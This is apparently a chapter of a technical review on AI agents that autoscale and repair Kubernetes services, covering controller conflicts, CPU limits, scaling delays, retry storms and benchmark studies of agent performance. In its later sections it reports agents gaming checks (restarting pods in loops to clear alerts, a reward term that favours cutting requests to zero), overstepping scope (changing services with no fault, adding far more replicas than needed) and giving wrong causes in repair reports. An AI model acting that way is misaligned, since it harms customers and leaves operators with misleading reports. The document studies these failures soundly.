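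An agent that edits requests does the VPA's job, so the warnings about the VPA apply to it. *Known limitations* advises against using the VPA and the HPA on the same CPU or memory metric. According to Gardener, the VPA moves the request close to actual use, which pushes utilisation towards 100% and above the HPA's target. The HPA then adds pods, use per pod falls, and the VPA lowers the request again.

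With the VPA's 15% margin and a steady load, utilisation is about 87%. If the HPA's target is 60%, ten replicas become 15, then 22, then 32 under the same load, until a maximum replica count or a minimum request stops the loop. If the target is 80%, the difference falls within the HPA's 10% tolerance, so it adds no replicas. The same pair of controllers can therefore run for months without trouble on one service but add unneeded replicas on another.

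Gardener's remedy is to have the HPA scale on absolute CPU use, such as 400m per pod, instead of a percentage of the request. After the agent's cut, the HPA would then leave the service at ten replicas. The reservation would fall to 2.5 cores, but the service would still use 4 and would depend on its nodes having the other 1.5 idle.

If those nodes filled up, each pod might get only the 250m it had reserved. The HPA would compare 250m with its 400m target and scale the overloaded service down to seven replicas.

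### The dispute over CPU limits

A pod can use spare CPU only up to its limit, and engineers disagree about whether services that must respond quickly should have CPU limits. Many operators set them as good practice. Kubernetes reserves its highest quality-of-service class for pods whose limits equal their requests, which encourages this practice. Shetty and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and IBM Research, argue that operators should remove CPU limits from services that must respond quickly.

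They reason that a limit throttles a pod that reaches it and does nothing to a pod that never does. When the limit and the request are equal, keeping usage safely below the limit costs money. In their tests on the social network application, meeting the latency target took requests 25% to 45% above the CPU that the pods used. Recovery time was also sensitive to the margin. When they raised the load by 25%, the service took four times as long to meet its target again with a scaling threshold of 70% as with one of 60%. On the hotel application, removing the limits reduced the CPU needed to meet a 20 ms target by 38% on average, and a prototype autoscaler built for pods without limits increased the saving to 51%.

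They also argue that limits set above requests can leave an autoscaler stuck. For example, a pod might have a request of 300m, a limit of 600m, and an autoscaler that adds a replica when use passes 400m. On a full node, the pod may get only its guaranteed 300m. Its use then never reaches 400m, so the autoscaler adds no replica and customers keep waiting. This hazard is real, but its cause is a scaling threshold set above the request. Removing the limit wouldn't help, because the pod would still get only 300m on that node. An agent can create this error by lowering the request.

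The engineers whom Shetty and colleagues interviewed gave three main reasons for keeping limits: predictable performance, protection from runaway programs on shared clusters, and control of the bill. Shetty and colleagues answer that requests already protect other applications on the node. In one test, two applications shared a four-core node. One stayed within its request of 1,100m while the other grew well past its 700m, and only the second slowed down. A limit also restricts usage whether it comes from a bug or a busy day, and if the service has an HPA, a runaway pod triggers more replicas. A cap on the whole application is enough to control the bill.

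This argument is persuasive for a pod that stays within its request, but weaker for one that depends on spare CPU. Such a pod is fast on an empty node and slows down when another team deploys something beside it. A limit would have exposed the slowness during testing. Shetty and colleagues accept limits for this kind of offline measurement and for background jobs, which can compete for processor cache and memory bandwidth in ways that CPU requests don't prevent.

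Other practitioners fall between the two positions. Dashtbani and Tahvildari warn that a service without limits or quotas is open to resource exhaustion, including through denial-of-service attacks. Uber assigns CPU shares and limits according to each service's importance, so that less important services slow down first. Gardener generally advises against CPU limits, but makes an exception when developers know their service's healthy range of CPU use. It would then set the limit at the top of that range, because use above it almost certainly comes from a program stuck in a loop.

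The evidence favours removing CPU limits for services that must respond quickly and have accurate CPU requests, though the percentages come from two benchmark applications and may not apply to others. An agent following this view has no reason to lower limits. Doing so risks throttling and saves nothing by itself, because Kubernetes fills nodes according to requests. The agent would be more useful keeping those requests accurate.

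The opposing view is that the CPU limit protects other teams' services, whose latency the agent probably doesn't measure. The agent shouldn't raise or remove a limit just because its own service gets faster. Some programs also set their thread count from the CPU limit, so removing it may change how they behave after the next restart.

The worst combination is for an agent to remove limits and also cut requests to save money. The case against limits relies on each pod's request guaranteeing it a share of CPU, and a request of 50m guarantees very little.

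The argument against CPU limits doesn't apply to memory, because a node can't easily take memory back from a running program. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a pod without a memory limit can consume all the memory on its node.

### Spare capacity that looks idle

Whether an agent cuts requests too far depends partly on what its designers reward. FIRM, the learned autoscaler mentioned earlier, receives a score of this form:

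$$\alpha \times \frac{\text{target latency}}{\text{current latency}} + (1-\alpha) \times \frac{\text{CPU used}}{\text{CPU limit}}$$

The second term rewards a close fit. It can't exceed 1, because a container can't use more than its limit. Shetty and colleagues point out that if the term used the request instead of the limit, it would grow without bound as the request approached zero, because a pod can use more than its request. The program would then learn to set the request close to zero. With $\alpha$ at one half, a pod that uses 300m of a 300m request and exactly meets its latency target scores 1. If the program cuts the request to 100m and latency doubles as a result, the score rises to 1.75. The researchers derived this failure from the formula and did not train an agent to show it.

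A more sensible score can still omit the value of standby capacity, which costs money every hour but helps customers only when something has broken. If nothing breaks during the period over which the agent is scored, removing the standby looks like a pure saving.

Uber runs its services in two regions and used to give each region enough capacity for all of its traffic. Bansal and colleagues analysed four years of failovers, in which one region takes over from the other. The severe ones, which moved more than half of Uber's cities near the weekly peak, took up fewer than 20 hours a year, or 0.23% of the time. Average CPU use was about 20%. A controller that sizes pods from the 90th percentile of past use, as the VPA does by default, or even from the 99th, would not allow for hours this rare. If the controller raised CPU use in both regions to 60%, a complete failover would require 120% of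 the surviving region's CPU capacity.

Uber couldn't rely on buying the missing capacity during a failover, because it would need several hundred thousand to a million cores within seconds to minutes, and none of the large cloud providers guarantees that.

Uber nevertheless cut its spare capacity. Over 11 months it removed 1.025 million of about 4 million cores, and average CPU use rose to 31%. Less important services now run in the standby capacity. During a severe failover they stop to free that capacity, and most of them restart in the cloud or on machines that normally run batch jobs. This is safe only if the important services keep working while the others are down, and Uber's tools found 4,155 dependencies that broke this rule. A central team of about 50 engineers led the work, many other teams repaired their own services, and the company ran about 43 drills in production. During a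 real 17-hour failover in January 2026, the availability of core trips stayed at 99.97%, and the surviving region averaged 50.2% CPU use.

Much of Uber's idle capacity was therefore replaceable, but an agent with access only to the usage figures could not have identified which part or found the 4,155 dependencies.

A Google outage in December 2020 showed what can happen when automation relies on usage figures alone. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that Google had started moving its login system to a new quota system in October, and that leftover parts of the old one wrongly recorded the login system's usage as zero. Automation later reduced the storage quota to match, causing an outage of about an hour that affected millions of people. No AI agent was involved, but an agent asked to reclaim unused capacity would work from the same kind of record.

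Autoscalers can cut costs without reducing reliability. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) reports 18% lower infrastructure cost and up to 31% less time violating the SLO than standard and tuned Kubernetes autoscalers. *BACC* (2026) uses the error budget, the share of bad responses an SLO permits (1% for a 99% target, for example). It keeps extra replicas when little of the budget is left and allows some slow responses when much is left. It met the SLO with fewer replicas than a fixed safety margin needed, both in simulation and with replayed traffic on Kubernetes.

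These results are good evidence that autoscalers can handle ordinary changes in traffic at lower cost, but much weaker evidence about rare failures, since a service can have its whole error budget left and still be unable to survive the loss of a region. The same caution applies to the 70% to 80% savings that ScaleOps claims for its platform, because some of those savings could come from removing standby capacity rather than waste.

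Operators can tell the agent which failure the service has to survive, instead of leaving it to infer this from past use. For a service split equally between two regions that must survive the loss of either one, the earlier formula gives a ceiling of 50% CPU use at peak, before any allowance for latency. The agent can then look for savings that keep CPU use within that ceiling.

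## Delay, oscillation and self-sustaining overload

A controller can choose the right service and the right size and still make an incident worse, because its measurements are delayed and its changes take time to take effect. By then, the load may have changed or another controller may have acted.

### Where the delay comes from

Measurement takes time. The HPA reads its metrics every 15 seconds, and a latency figure is reliable only if it is calculated from enough finished requests. A shop that serves 10,000 page loads a minute serves about 830 in five seconds, so a p99 calculated over five seconds depends on the slowest eight.

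The next delay is the decision itself, which takes almost no time with the HPA's formula and took about 4.2 seconds with ARBITER's single model call. A tool-using agent is much slower. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults planted in a live Kubernetes system, reports mean times of 114 to 675 seconds to diagnose a fault and 376 to 1,349 seconds to mitigate it, depending on the agent and model. Runs that hit the 30-minute timeout count as 30 minutes, which raises these averages. The agents typically ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change, so the earliest readings could be minutes old by then.

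Kubernetes then has to find a node for each new pod, which is quick unless the cluster needs another machine. After that, the program has to start. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a service that loads a large AI model can take from tens of seconds to minutes to start from zero, because it has to copy many gigabytes of model weights. Finally, the pod has to warm up. It runs slowly at first because its caches are empty and its connections aren't open yet. If Kubernetes marks the pod ready too early, customers get slow responses.

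### Ordering the same pods twice

Suppose a service needs ten replicas and has six. New replicas take 120 seconds to start serving, and every 60 seconds an agent compares the number serving with the ten needed.

| Time | Serving | Starting | Shortfall the agent computes | Pods it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 60 s | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 120 s | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 s | 14 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

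The service ends up with 14 replicas, although the agent computed the shortfall correctly each time. If the start-up delay is $d$, the interval between checks is $\tau$, and the service has $N_0$ replicas but needs $N^*$, the final count is

$$N_0 + \left\lceil \frac{d}{\tau} \right\rceil (N^* - N_0)$$

Checking more often makes the overshoot worse. With a check every 15 seconds, the agent would order four pods eight times and end with 38.

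One remedy is to count the replicas already requested. At 60 seconds the agent would then compute 10 − (6 + 4) = 0 and do nothing. The HPA achieves the same effect by counting pods without metrics as idle. In the example, six pods at 167% of the target and four at 0% average 100%, so the formula gives ten again. An agent that repeats "add four" lacks this protection.

Counting requested pods is risky because they may never start. If the cluster is full and the four pods stay pending, an agent that keeps counting them will leave the service short of capacity. The agent needs a deadline after which it stops counting a pod that hasn't started.

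The other remedy is to wait at least 120 seconds between actions, so that the effect of one is visible before the next. This is simpler, but it slows the response to a sudden surge. Suppose each replica serves 50 requests per second, and 30 seconds into the example demand jumps to a level that needs 20 replicas. If the agent counts pending pods, it orders ten more replicas at 60 seconds and has them at 180. If it waits instead, it orders them at 120 seconds and has them at 240. The service is ten replicas short during that extra minute, so 30,000 requests queue or fail.

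Slow decisions can also overwrite newer ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage of DynamoDB, a database service. Several copies of a conventional program were updating the service's network addresses, and each checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy was unusually slow, and by the time it reached the main address record, another had applied a newer plan. The slow copy replaced that plan with its old one, and a clean-up step then deleted the old plan and every address in it. New connections failed for almost three hours. An agent that investigates for ten minutes and then acts on its first readings takes the same risk.

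### Oscillation and the stabilisation window

An agent that has 14 replicas will probably remove four. If traffic rises again a minute later, it has to add them back and wait another 120 seconds. Capacity then swings above and below what the service needs, because each correction takes effect after the condition that prompted it has passed. The downward swings do more harm, since stopping a pod is usually much faster than starting one.

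The established remedy is the HPA's stabilisation window, which keeps it from scaling below the highest result of the past five minutes. If the recent results were 10, 7, 9 and 6, the HPA stays at ten pods. By default it applies no such window when adding pods, so it can respond quickly to a shortage. The drawback is up to five minutes of surplus capacity after each peak, which usually does less harm than two minutes of slow pages. The window doesn't help with traffic that rises and falls over longer periods, and it doesn't prevent duplicate requests for pods when scaling up.

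The stabilization window also can't resolve a conflict between two controllers. Suppose six pods run at 60% CPU, which is exactly the HPA's target, but latency is too high, so an agent raises the count to ten. CPU use falls to 36%, the HPA's formula gives six, and once the window has passed the HPA removes the four extra pods. Latency rises, and the agent adds them again. The window lengthens each cycle but doesn't stop the cycles from repeating. The agent could instead raise the HPA's minimum to ten, so that only the HPA sets the pod count and it doesn't remove the extra pods.

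The Kubernetes documentation warns of similar loops between other components, for example when one adds a label and another keeps removing it. It suggests searching the cluster's audit log for a field that repeatedly changes and reverts. The same search would reveal an agent and an autoscaler overriding each other's changes to a replica count.

### Two incidents without an AI agent

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an oscillation at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular "heartbeat" messages, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one, which is sensible if the silent server has crashed.

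After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became so busy that they missed heartbeats too. The manager put them to sleep, which took effect at once, and woke replacements, which took longer. Meanwhile, the servers still active had even more work and missed their own heartbeats. By the time the replacements were running, the old servers were asleep, so the new ones became overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed machines had recovered.

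Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that tracks which servers are already waking and delays every removal. The delay must exceed the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout, so with a 60-second wake-up and a 10-second timeout, the manager would wait more than 70 seconds before putting a silent server to sleep. They proved that this version recovers, but their model assumes that overload disappears as soon as enough servers are active. Real servers that need to warm up would need a longer delay.

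In the other incident, which did not involve AI, the VPA began evicting critical system pods in a continuous loop. Thibault Jamet, who runs the Kubernetes platform at Adevinta, a European group of online marketplaces, described it in KubeFM's *VerticalPodAutoscaler Went Rogue* (2025). The platform had about 30 clusters and 2,000 nodes, and handled up to 300,000 requests per second.

The VPA consists of three programs. A recommender computes the right size for a pod, an updater evicts pods whose size is wrong, and a webhook (a small service that Kubernetes calls whenever it creates a pod) writes the new size into the replacement. At Adevinta, the webhook was timing out. If Kubernetes creates a replacement without the webhook's response, the pod gets the old size, and the updater may evict it again.

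Jamet's team read the VPA's source code and traced the timeouts to a default limit on how fast the VPA could send requests to Kubernetes. A separate 2022 bug report to Red Hat lists that default as five requests per second with bursts of ten, and includes logs of requests delayed by 11 and 21 seconds. The loop may have sustained itself, since every eviction leads to another pod creation and another webhook call. Jamet recommends monitoring webhook latency and the eviction rate. An agent that retries a resize whenever the size is still wrong could cause the same loop, so it should stop after a failed attempt and find out why the change didn't take effect.

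### Metastable failure

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the framework in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) and remarked that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and others already knew the pattern.

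The framework has three states. A stable service has a low enough load to recover from any temporary overload. A vulnerable service handles its normal load but might not recover from an overload. In the metastable failure state, the service is permanently overloaded and completes very little useful work. A trigger, such as a traffic spike, pushes a vulnerable service into that state, and a feedback loop called the sustaining effect keeps it there.

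Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can process.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some reports lacked the detail to be certain. They added one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and the outages typically lasted for hours.

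### A retry storm, step by step

A retry storm is a metastable failure that clients sustain by resending unanswered requests. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, a server can process 35 requests per time step and customers send 30. A client resends an unanswered request every four steps.

A short surge that leaves 100 requests in the queue is harmless. The wait is about three steps, so no client retries, and the server's spare capacity of five requests per step clears the queue in 20 steps. Once the backlog exceeds about 140 requests, which take four steps to process, each new request is still waiting when its client sends a second copy. The server then receives 60 requests per step instead of 30, and the queue grows by 25 per step even though customer demand has returned to normal.

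The overload then grows quickly. If 1,000 requests are waiting, their clients send 250 copies per step on top of the 30 new requests, which is eight times what the server can process. The server also wastes much of its work on copies of requests it has already answered.

Overload can also sustain itself without retries. In the Twitter case, longer queues filled the program's memory, so it spent more time on garbage collection (finding and freeing memory it no longer needed). That slowed its real work and lengthened the queues further.

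Huang and colleagues derive a load below which the service always recovers. If amplification can multiply the work by at most $w_L$ and divide the capacity by at most $w_C$, a service with normal capacity $C$ is stable as long as its normal load is below

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C}{w_L \, w_C}$$

With at most two retries per request, the work can triple, so the service is stable below a third of its capacity if that capacity doesn't degrade. With unlimited retries it is never stable. One Cassandra database cluster in the study was running at 10% to 30% of capacity, so a cost-saving agent would probably have considered it oversized. At that load, the cluster recovered on its own after a severe trigger ended.

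### When to add replicas and when to shed load

Adding replicas can stop a retry storm if they arrive early and relieve the overloaded component. In the model, doubling the server's capacity to 70 when the backlog is 150 cuts the wait to about two steps, and the retries stop. If the same doubling comes when the backlog is 1,000, the server receives 280 requests per step and can handle only 70. The delays described earlier matter most here because the capacity needed grows while the agent investigates and the pods start.

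Adding replicas worsens an overload when the bottleneck is a dependency they all call, like the database in the earlier example, because each new replica adds connections and retries. According to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS blames major outage on automated activity*, AWS's December 2021 outage began this way, when an automated scaling operation on one service caused a surge of connections from clients on AWS's internal network. The surge overwhelmed the devices linking that network to the main one, and the resulting delays led to more connection attempts and retries. Huang and colleagues list the outage as lasting 9.3 hours.

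Sometimes operators can't add capacity until they have reduced the load. In September 2015, storage servers at DynamoDB kept retrying requests to an internal service for the list of data they hold, and about 55% of customers' requests failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that engineers tried several times to add capacity, but the service was too busy to process their administrative commands. At 5:06 a.m. they decided to pause requests to it. Retries fell, the service could process the commands, and the engineers added significant capacity before letting traffic back in. Most customers could resume normal operations at 7:10 a.m.

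Load shedding means pausing or rejecting some requests so that the rest succeed. Engineers used it in over half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied, but knowing how much to shed is hard. At Twitter, operators shed load three times during the failure, and the success rate stayed below its objective for many minutes until services restarted. Restarts help because they empty the queues. In the 2025 AWS outage, the system that manages physical servers stayed in what AWS calls congestive collapse after DynamoDB had recovered at 2:25. Its work kept timing out and going back into the queue. Engineers began throttling new work and restarting selected machines at 4:14, and the system had caught up by 5:28.

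Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider load shedding a poor remedy because it leaves the cause in place. They recommend making clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or having the server process first attempts before retries. Either is better than shedding load if engineers have built it in beforehand. During an incident, though, shedding is often the only option that works fast enough, and an agent that can only change capacity can't do it. None of the ARBITER actions described earlier rejects traffic, for example. Such an agent should call an engineer when load stays high after the trigger has gone, instead of repeatedly adding replicas.

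### SREGym's metastable problems

To do that, an agent has to recognise the pattern, which Clark and colleagues' tests suggest is difficult. One of their problems uses a hotel-booking application whose services wait only 50 ms for a connection and retry up to 30 times. The benchmark sends it 3,000 requests per second, which makes it vulnerable, and then briefly loads the processors. Requests time out together, and the retries continue after that load has gone. If services use all 30 retries, each request can turn into 31, so Huang and colleagues' formula implies that the application would be stable only below about 3% of its capacity.

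Each metastable problem in SREGym combines a fault in the application, such as this retry setting, with a constraint on the infrastructure, such as a cap on CPU or memory. The constraint produces no errors, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the configuration. Clark and colleagues tested three agents (Stratus, Claude Code and Codex) with models from early 2026, and ran every problem three times for each combination of agent and model. The agents reliably found the application fault, but none identified both causes in any run. In one run, Codex found the constraint but dismissed the application fault as a side effect. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results may understate what agents can do now.

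Some runs recovered anyway after the agents corrected the application's setting and restarted the affected services, which cleared the accumulated retries. The agents hadn't found the constraint, so they presumably left it in place, and the application would have less room to absorb the next surge.

Other runs went wrong from the start. In one problem, a bad setting forced programs to collect garbage far too often in a part of the cluster with little spare capacity. An agent noticed in the traces a gap of about 300 ms between two services and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 ms in each direction. It proposed repairs to this nonexistent rule and never restarted the programs.

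## Misdiagnosis and overreach by the agent

An agent can have fresh measurements and plenty of time and still misjudge an incident. If it blames the wrong component, any capacity it adds goes to the wrong place. It can also do more than the situation requires, such as running seven replicas when three would be enough, or change something the operator told it to leave alone. Most of the evidence comes from test clusters, where researchers introduce the faults themselves and so know the right answer.

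### Repairing one incident at a time

Clark and colleagues built 90 problems for SREGym, the benchmark that the retry storm described earlier came from. In each problem, an agent first submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the live system. A language model grades the diagnosis with a nine-question checklist, and its grade matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The benchmark then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

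The researchers ran the problems with and without noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod restarting or a network link dropping packets.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Successful repair, with noise | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 41.9% | 26.7% |
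| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |

Without noise, the agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems. Noise made every agent's diagnoses less accurate, but its effect on repairs varied. Claude Code repaired about as many problems as it did without noise, while Stratus, using the same model, repaired far fewer, partly because it often ran out of time.

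These checks cover the fault and the health of the system, so an agent that fixes the fault but also doubles an unrelated memory limit would still pass. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) applies a stricter test to newer models. Its 20 tasks use full applications, including an online shop and a business-management system, and give the agent narrower permissions. After the agent finishes, the benchmark checks how the service handles new traffic. It also restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and it fails any repair that damaged data or went outside the allowed scope. For example, an agent can't pass by emptying a queue to clear a backlog.

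The best of ten agent configurations passed 64.3% of its runs. A failure rate of about one in three is high for an agent with permission to change a live service. The figure isn't comparable with SREGym's because the tasks and checks differ. Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

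### Stopping at the first anomaly

All the agents in SREGym tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault and stop looking for others. Some containers in the test applications have low memory limits, which are easy to find and look like a problem, so agents blamed them for faults unrelated to memory.

In one problem, the researchers removed an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) from a shop's front end. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus found a different service with a low memory limit and blamed that. Clark and colleagues report that after fixating on a limit, the agent raises it, which does not fix the fault.

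In another problem, a changed database password caused the service that used the database to crash. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, even though they had seen that the service could reach the database over the network but couldn't complete a connection, which is what a failed login looks like. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause but still concluded that the problem was memory.

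A third problem simulated a failing disk. The agents' explanations included customers overwhelming a cache, and no agent proposed examining the disk. The obvious next step for an agent with that explanation is to enlarge the cache.

Unlike the HPA, these agents could apply other remedies, but they still favoured adding capacity because a tight resource limit was the first anomaly they found. Access to more evidence therefore helps only if an agent keeps investigating after finding one explanation.

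### Working repairs after wrong diagnoses

SREGym's agents repaired 68% to 89% of the problems they had diagnosed correctly and 22% to 62% of those they had misdiagnosed. In the table above, subtracting "both" from "successful repair" gives the share of runs in which the agent repaired a fault it had misdiagnosed. For Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, that is 78.5 − 54.8 = 23.7 points, or 30% of its successful repairs. For Codex, it is 16% of successful repairs.

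Clark and colleagues observed that the agent sometimes recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that usually works for it, without understanding the cause. In other runs, the agent saw that the failure persisted, dropped its first explanation and tried again. Stratus, which can undo a failed attempt, averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one when run with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

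This is favorable for anyone who mainly wants the service restored. Engineers also restore services before they understand why they failed, and an agent that monitors the result of its change can correct itself.

But each failed attempt changed a running system, which in production would have been serving customers. A high repair rate is also weaker evidence than it appears that the agent will fix the next incident. An agent that cleared a misdiagnosed fault by adding memory may add memory again when the same symptom has a cause that more memory won't fix. After the first repair the service is healthy but the agent's report gives the wrong cause, so the engineer who reads it has a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the larger limit.

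A benchmark can hide misdiagnosis if it counts a cleared alert as a successful repair. Clark and colleagues note that an agent can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, by restarting pods in a loop, which clears the alert without fixing the defect. An operator who judges an agent by how many alerts it clears would also mistake these restarts for repairs.

### Sixty faults in an hour

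On-call engineers sometimes have to handle several incidents at once, or incidents that aren't clearly described. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) planted about sixty faults in an hour in a running application, with around six active at once on average and 10 or 11 at the peak. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. The benchmark started the agent every 120 seconds, showed it all the alerts so far, and gave it 110 seconds to investigate and act. The agent could change replica counts, restart services, roll them back and edit their configuration.

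For each fault, a method earns a third of the credit for grouping the fault's alerts into an incident, a third for naming the faulty service and exactly what was wrong with it, and a third for a repair that works while the fault is still active. Each third counts only if the method has earned the ones before it. The final score is the average over all faults, out of 100.

The best of the ten methods scored 41.3, almost all of it for grouping and locating. No method made a verified repair to more than 2.4% of the faults. Runbook, a fixed table of rules that uses no language model, reached that rate, and its score of 33.5 beat 17 of the 18 combinations of a method and a language model.

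The test conditions explain some of this. Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of under $8 a run, and they point out that neither is the most capable model available. The agents also had very little time. The fastest combination that repaired anything had a median repair time of 411 seconds, and by then the benchmark had already removed many of the faults.

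In one case, Claude Code (running one of those two models instead of Claude) identified the service that had a bad release. It made two configuration changes that didn't help, then submitted a third edit that the benchmark rejected. It finally rolled the service back two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the rollback to take effect.

ReAct, a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, repaired a larger share of faults when there were fewer of them. With Kimi K2.5, it repaired 0.6% of faults in the sixty-fault runs, 18% with ten faults, and half with five. The faults in these shorter runs also stayed in place until the end, so the agent had more time as well as fewer problems, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

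Lack of time isn't the whole explanation, because most of the methods did act. Tian and colleagues sorted each executed action by whether it touched a service that had an active fault. With Kimi K2.5, the two language-model methods that acted most were Keep-agent, which groups alerts by rules and then asks the model for a plan, and RAG, which leaves the grouping to the model as well. They executed 69 and 68 actions, of which 46% and 47% hit no live fault. That comes to about 32 changes each to services where the researchers had no fault running. (Changing a neighbouring service occasionally repairs a fault, so some of these may have helped.)

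ReAct chose its targets better, but 44 of its 46 actions addressed faults that it never repaired. Tian and colleagues conclude that when these methods act, they usually act on the right service but apply a remedy that doesn't fix it. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in repairs that followed correct diagnoses.

Runbook can scale a service when scaling can't fix the fault. One of its rules sets the replica count to two when a service should have pods but none are available. The benchmark's faults include a release that names a nonexistent container image, which would prevent the second pod from starting as well as the first. Of the 179 actions Runbook took, four targeted the faulty service in cases where it repaired the fault.

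### Whether customers were better off

A repair rate leaves out the harm that an agent does along the way. Tian and colleagues therefore also estimated how many customer requests went badly during each run:

$$D = \int \min\{1,\; e(t) + \ell(t)\}\; q(t)\, dt$$

Here $q(t)$ is the number of requests per second arriving at the application, $e(t)$ is the share that fail, and $\ell(t)$ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds. The degradation level is $D$ for the agent's run divided by $D$ for a run with the same schedule of faults and no agent. If 240 requests fail or take too long without the agent and 300 do with it, the level is 125%, which means the agent made things worse for customers.

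Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model exceeded 100%. RAG had the worst result, 150.5%, with Kimi K2.5, but reached 93.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. OpsMem, a diagnosis method, had the best result, 77.4%, with GPT-5.6 Luna, but was at 124.3% with Kimi K2.5. Runbook was at 111% despite its good score.

The results of the methods that hardly acted suggest caution with these numbers. ORBIT never changed anything, yet its levels were 92.8% and 98.6%, so differences of a few points from 100% mean little. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 made only five changes in three runs. Either one of them was very damaging or the measure varies a lot from run to run, and Tian and colleagues compared each schedule with only one no-action recording. Keep-agent made almost the same number of changes as RAG with the same model, and a similar share of them missed, yet its level was 92.1%.

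The measure is worth copying for operators because it would catch an agent that repairs one service while slowing down three others. But there are too few runs to rank the methods yet, and the measure doesn't show how much of the extra harm the agents' changes caused.

### Leaving the model free to investigate

The way developers build these agents may be part of the problem. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five published diagnosis agents with three much simpler harnesses, the programs that feed data to a model and carry out its actions, on 90 recorded incidents from eight public datasets. The developers of the published agents had fixed many of the steps in advance. Of the simpler harnesses, one sends the model a package of evidence in a single call, one lets the model query the data, and one is the coding agent Codex.

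With three mid-range models, the simple harnesses ranked a true root cause first in 65% to 77% of the incidents, compared with 16% to 53% for the published agents. With stronger models, Codex did so in 87% to 89% of them.

In one incident, an online shop's inventory service became unreachable. It reported no errors because no requests were arriving, while the cart service that depended on it logged hundreds of refused connections. One of the published agents followed a procedure that never read the logs, and it wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. Another traced the chain of calls and also stopped at the cart service, because it couldn't detect a service that had stopped receiving calls. The simple harnesses found the refused connections and correctly identified the inventory service. Scaling up the cart service would not have helped, because the new pods couldn't have reached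 the inventory service either.

Stronger models also gave more consistent answers. Bi and colleagues ran each incident three times. With GPT-6 Luna, the two harnesses that investigate in several steps were inconsistent on about a third of the incidents, getting them right in some runs and wrong in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7% or 8%.

These results seem to conflict with SRE-Marathon, where rules for grouping alerts did well and Codex scored only 8.1 and 20.4. However, the two studies used different models and tasks. Bi and colleagues gave each method the time window of a single incident, a list of candidate components and up to an hour. SRE-Marathon's agents had to work out which alerts belonged together, in under two minutes at a time. Fixed rules plausibly help to sort large numbers of alerts but hinder an agent once it is investigating one incident.

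Bi and colleagues also tested only diagnosis, on recorded data, so no agent could break anything. Their result supports letting a model choose what it reads, but doesn't show that it should be free to choose what it changes. They also haven't shown that the fixed steps cause the lower accuracy, which they say would require removing the steps from one of the published agents and testing it again.

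### Scaling beyond what the task needs

An agent that diagnoses a problem correctly still has to decide how much capacity to add. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested this with 21 models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes and had to keep its own request queue and response time healthy. The instructions didn't mention replicas. Each model had ten trials in the load-balancing scenario, where three replicas were enough.

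Fourteen of the 21 models went past three replicas at least once. Qwen2.5-72B did so in every trial and created 66 replicas in total, while the Claude models solved the same task with 20. o4-mini went past three in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 30%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. GPT-4o did so in only one of its ten trials, but it created 38 replicas in total, so that trial must have produced more than ten.

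The researchers present these results as a risk of self-replication, since each new replica is a copy of the agent. Over-scaling describes this scenario better, because adding copies was the expected remedy and the only error was the number added.

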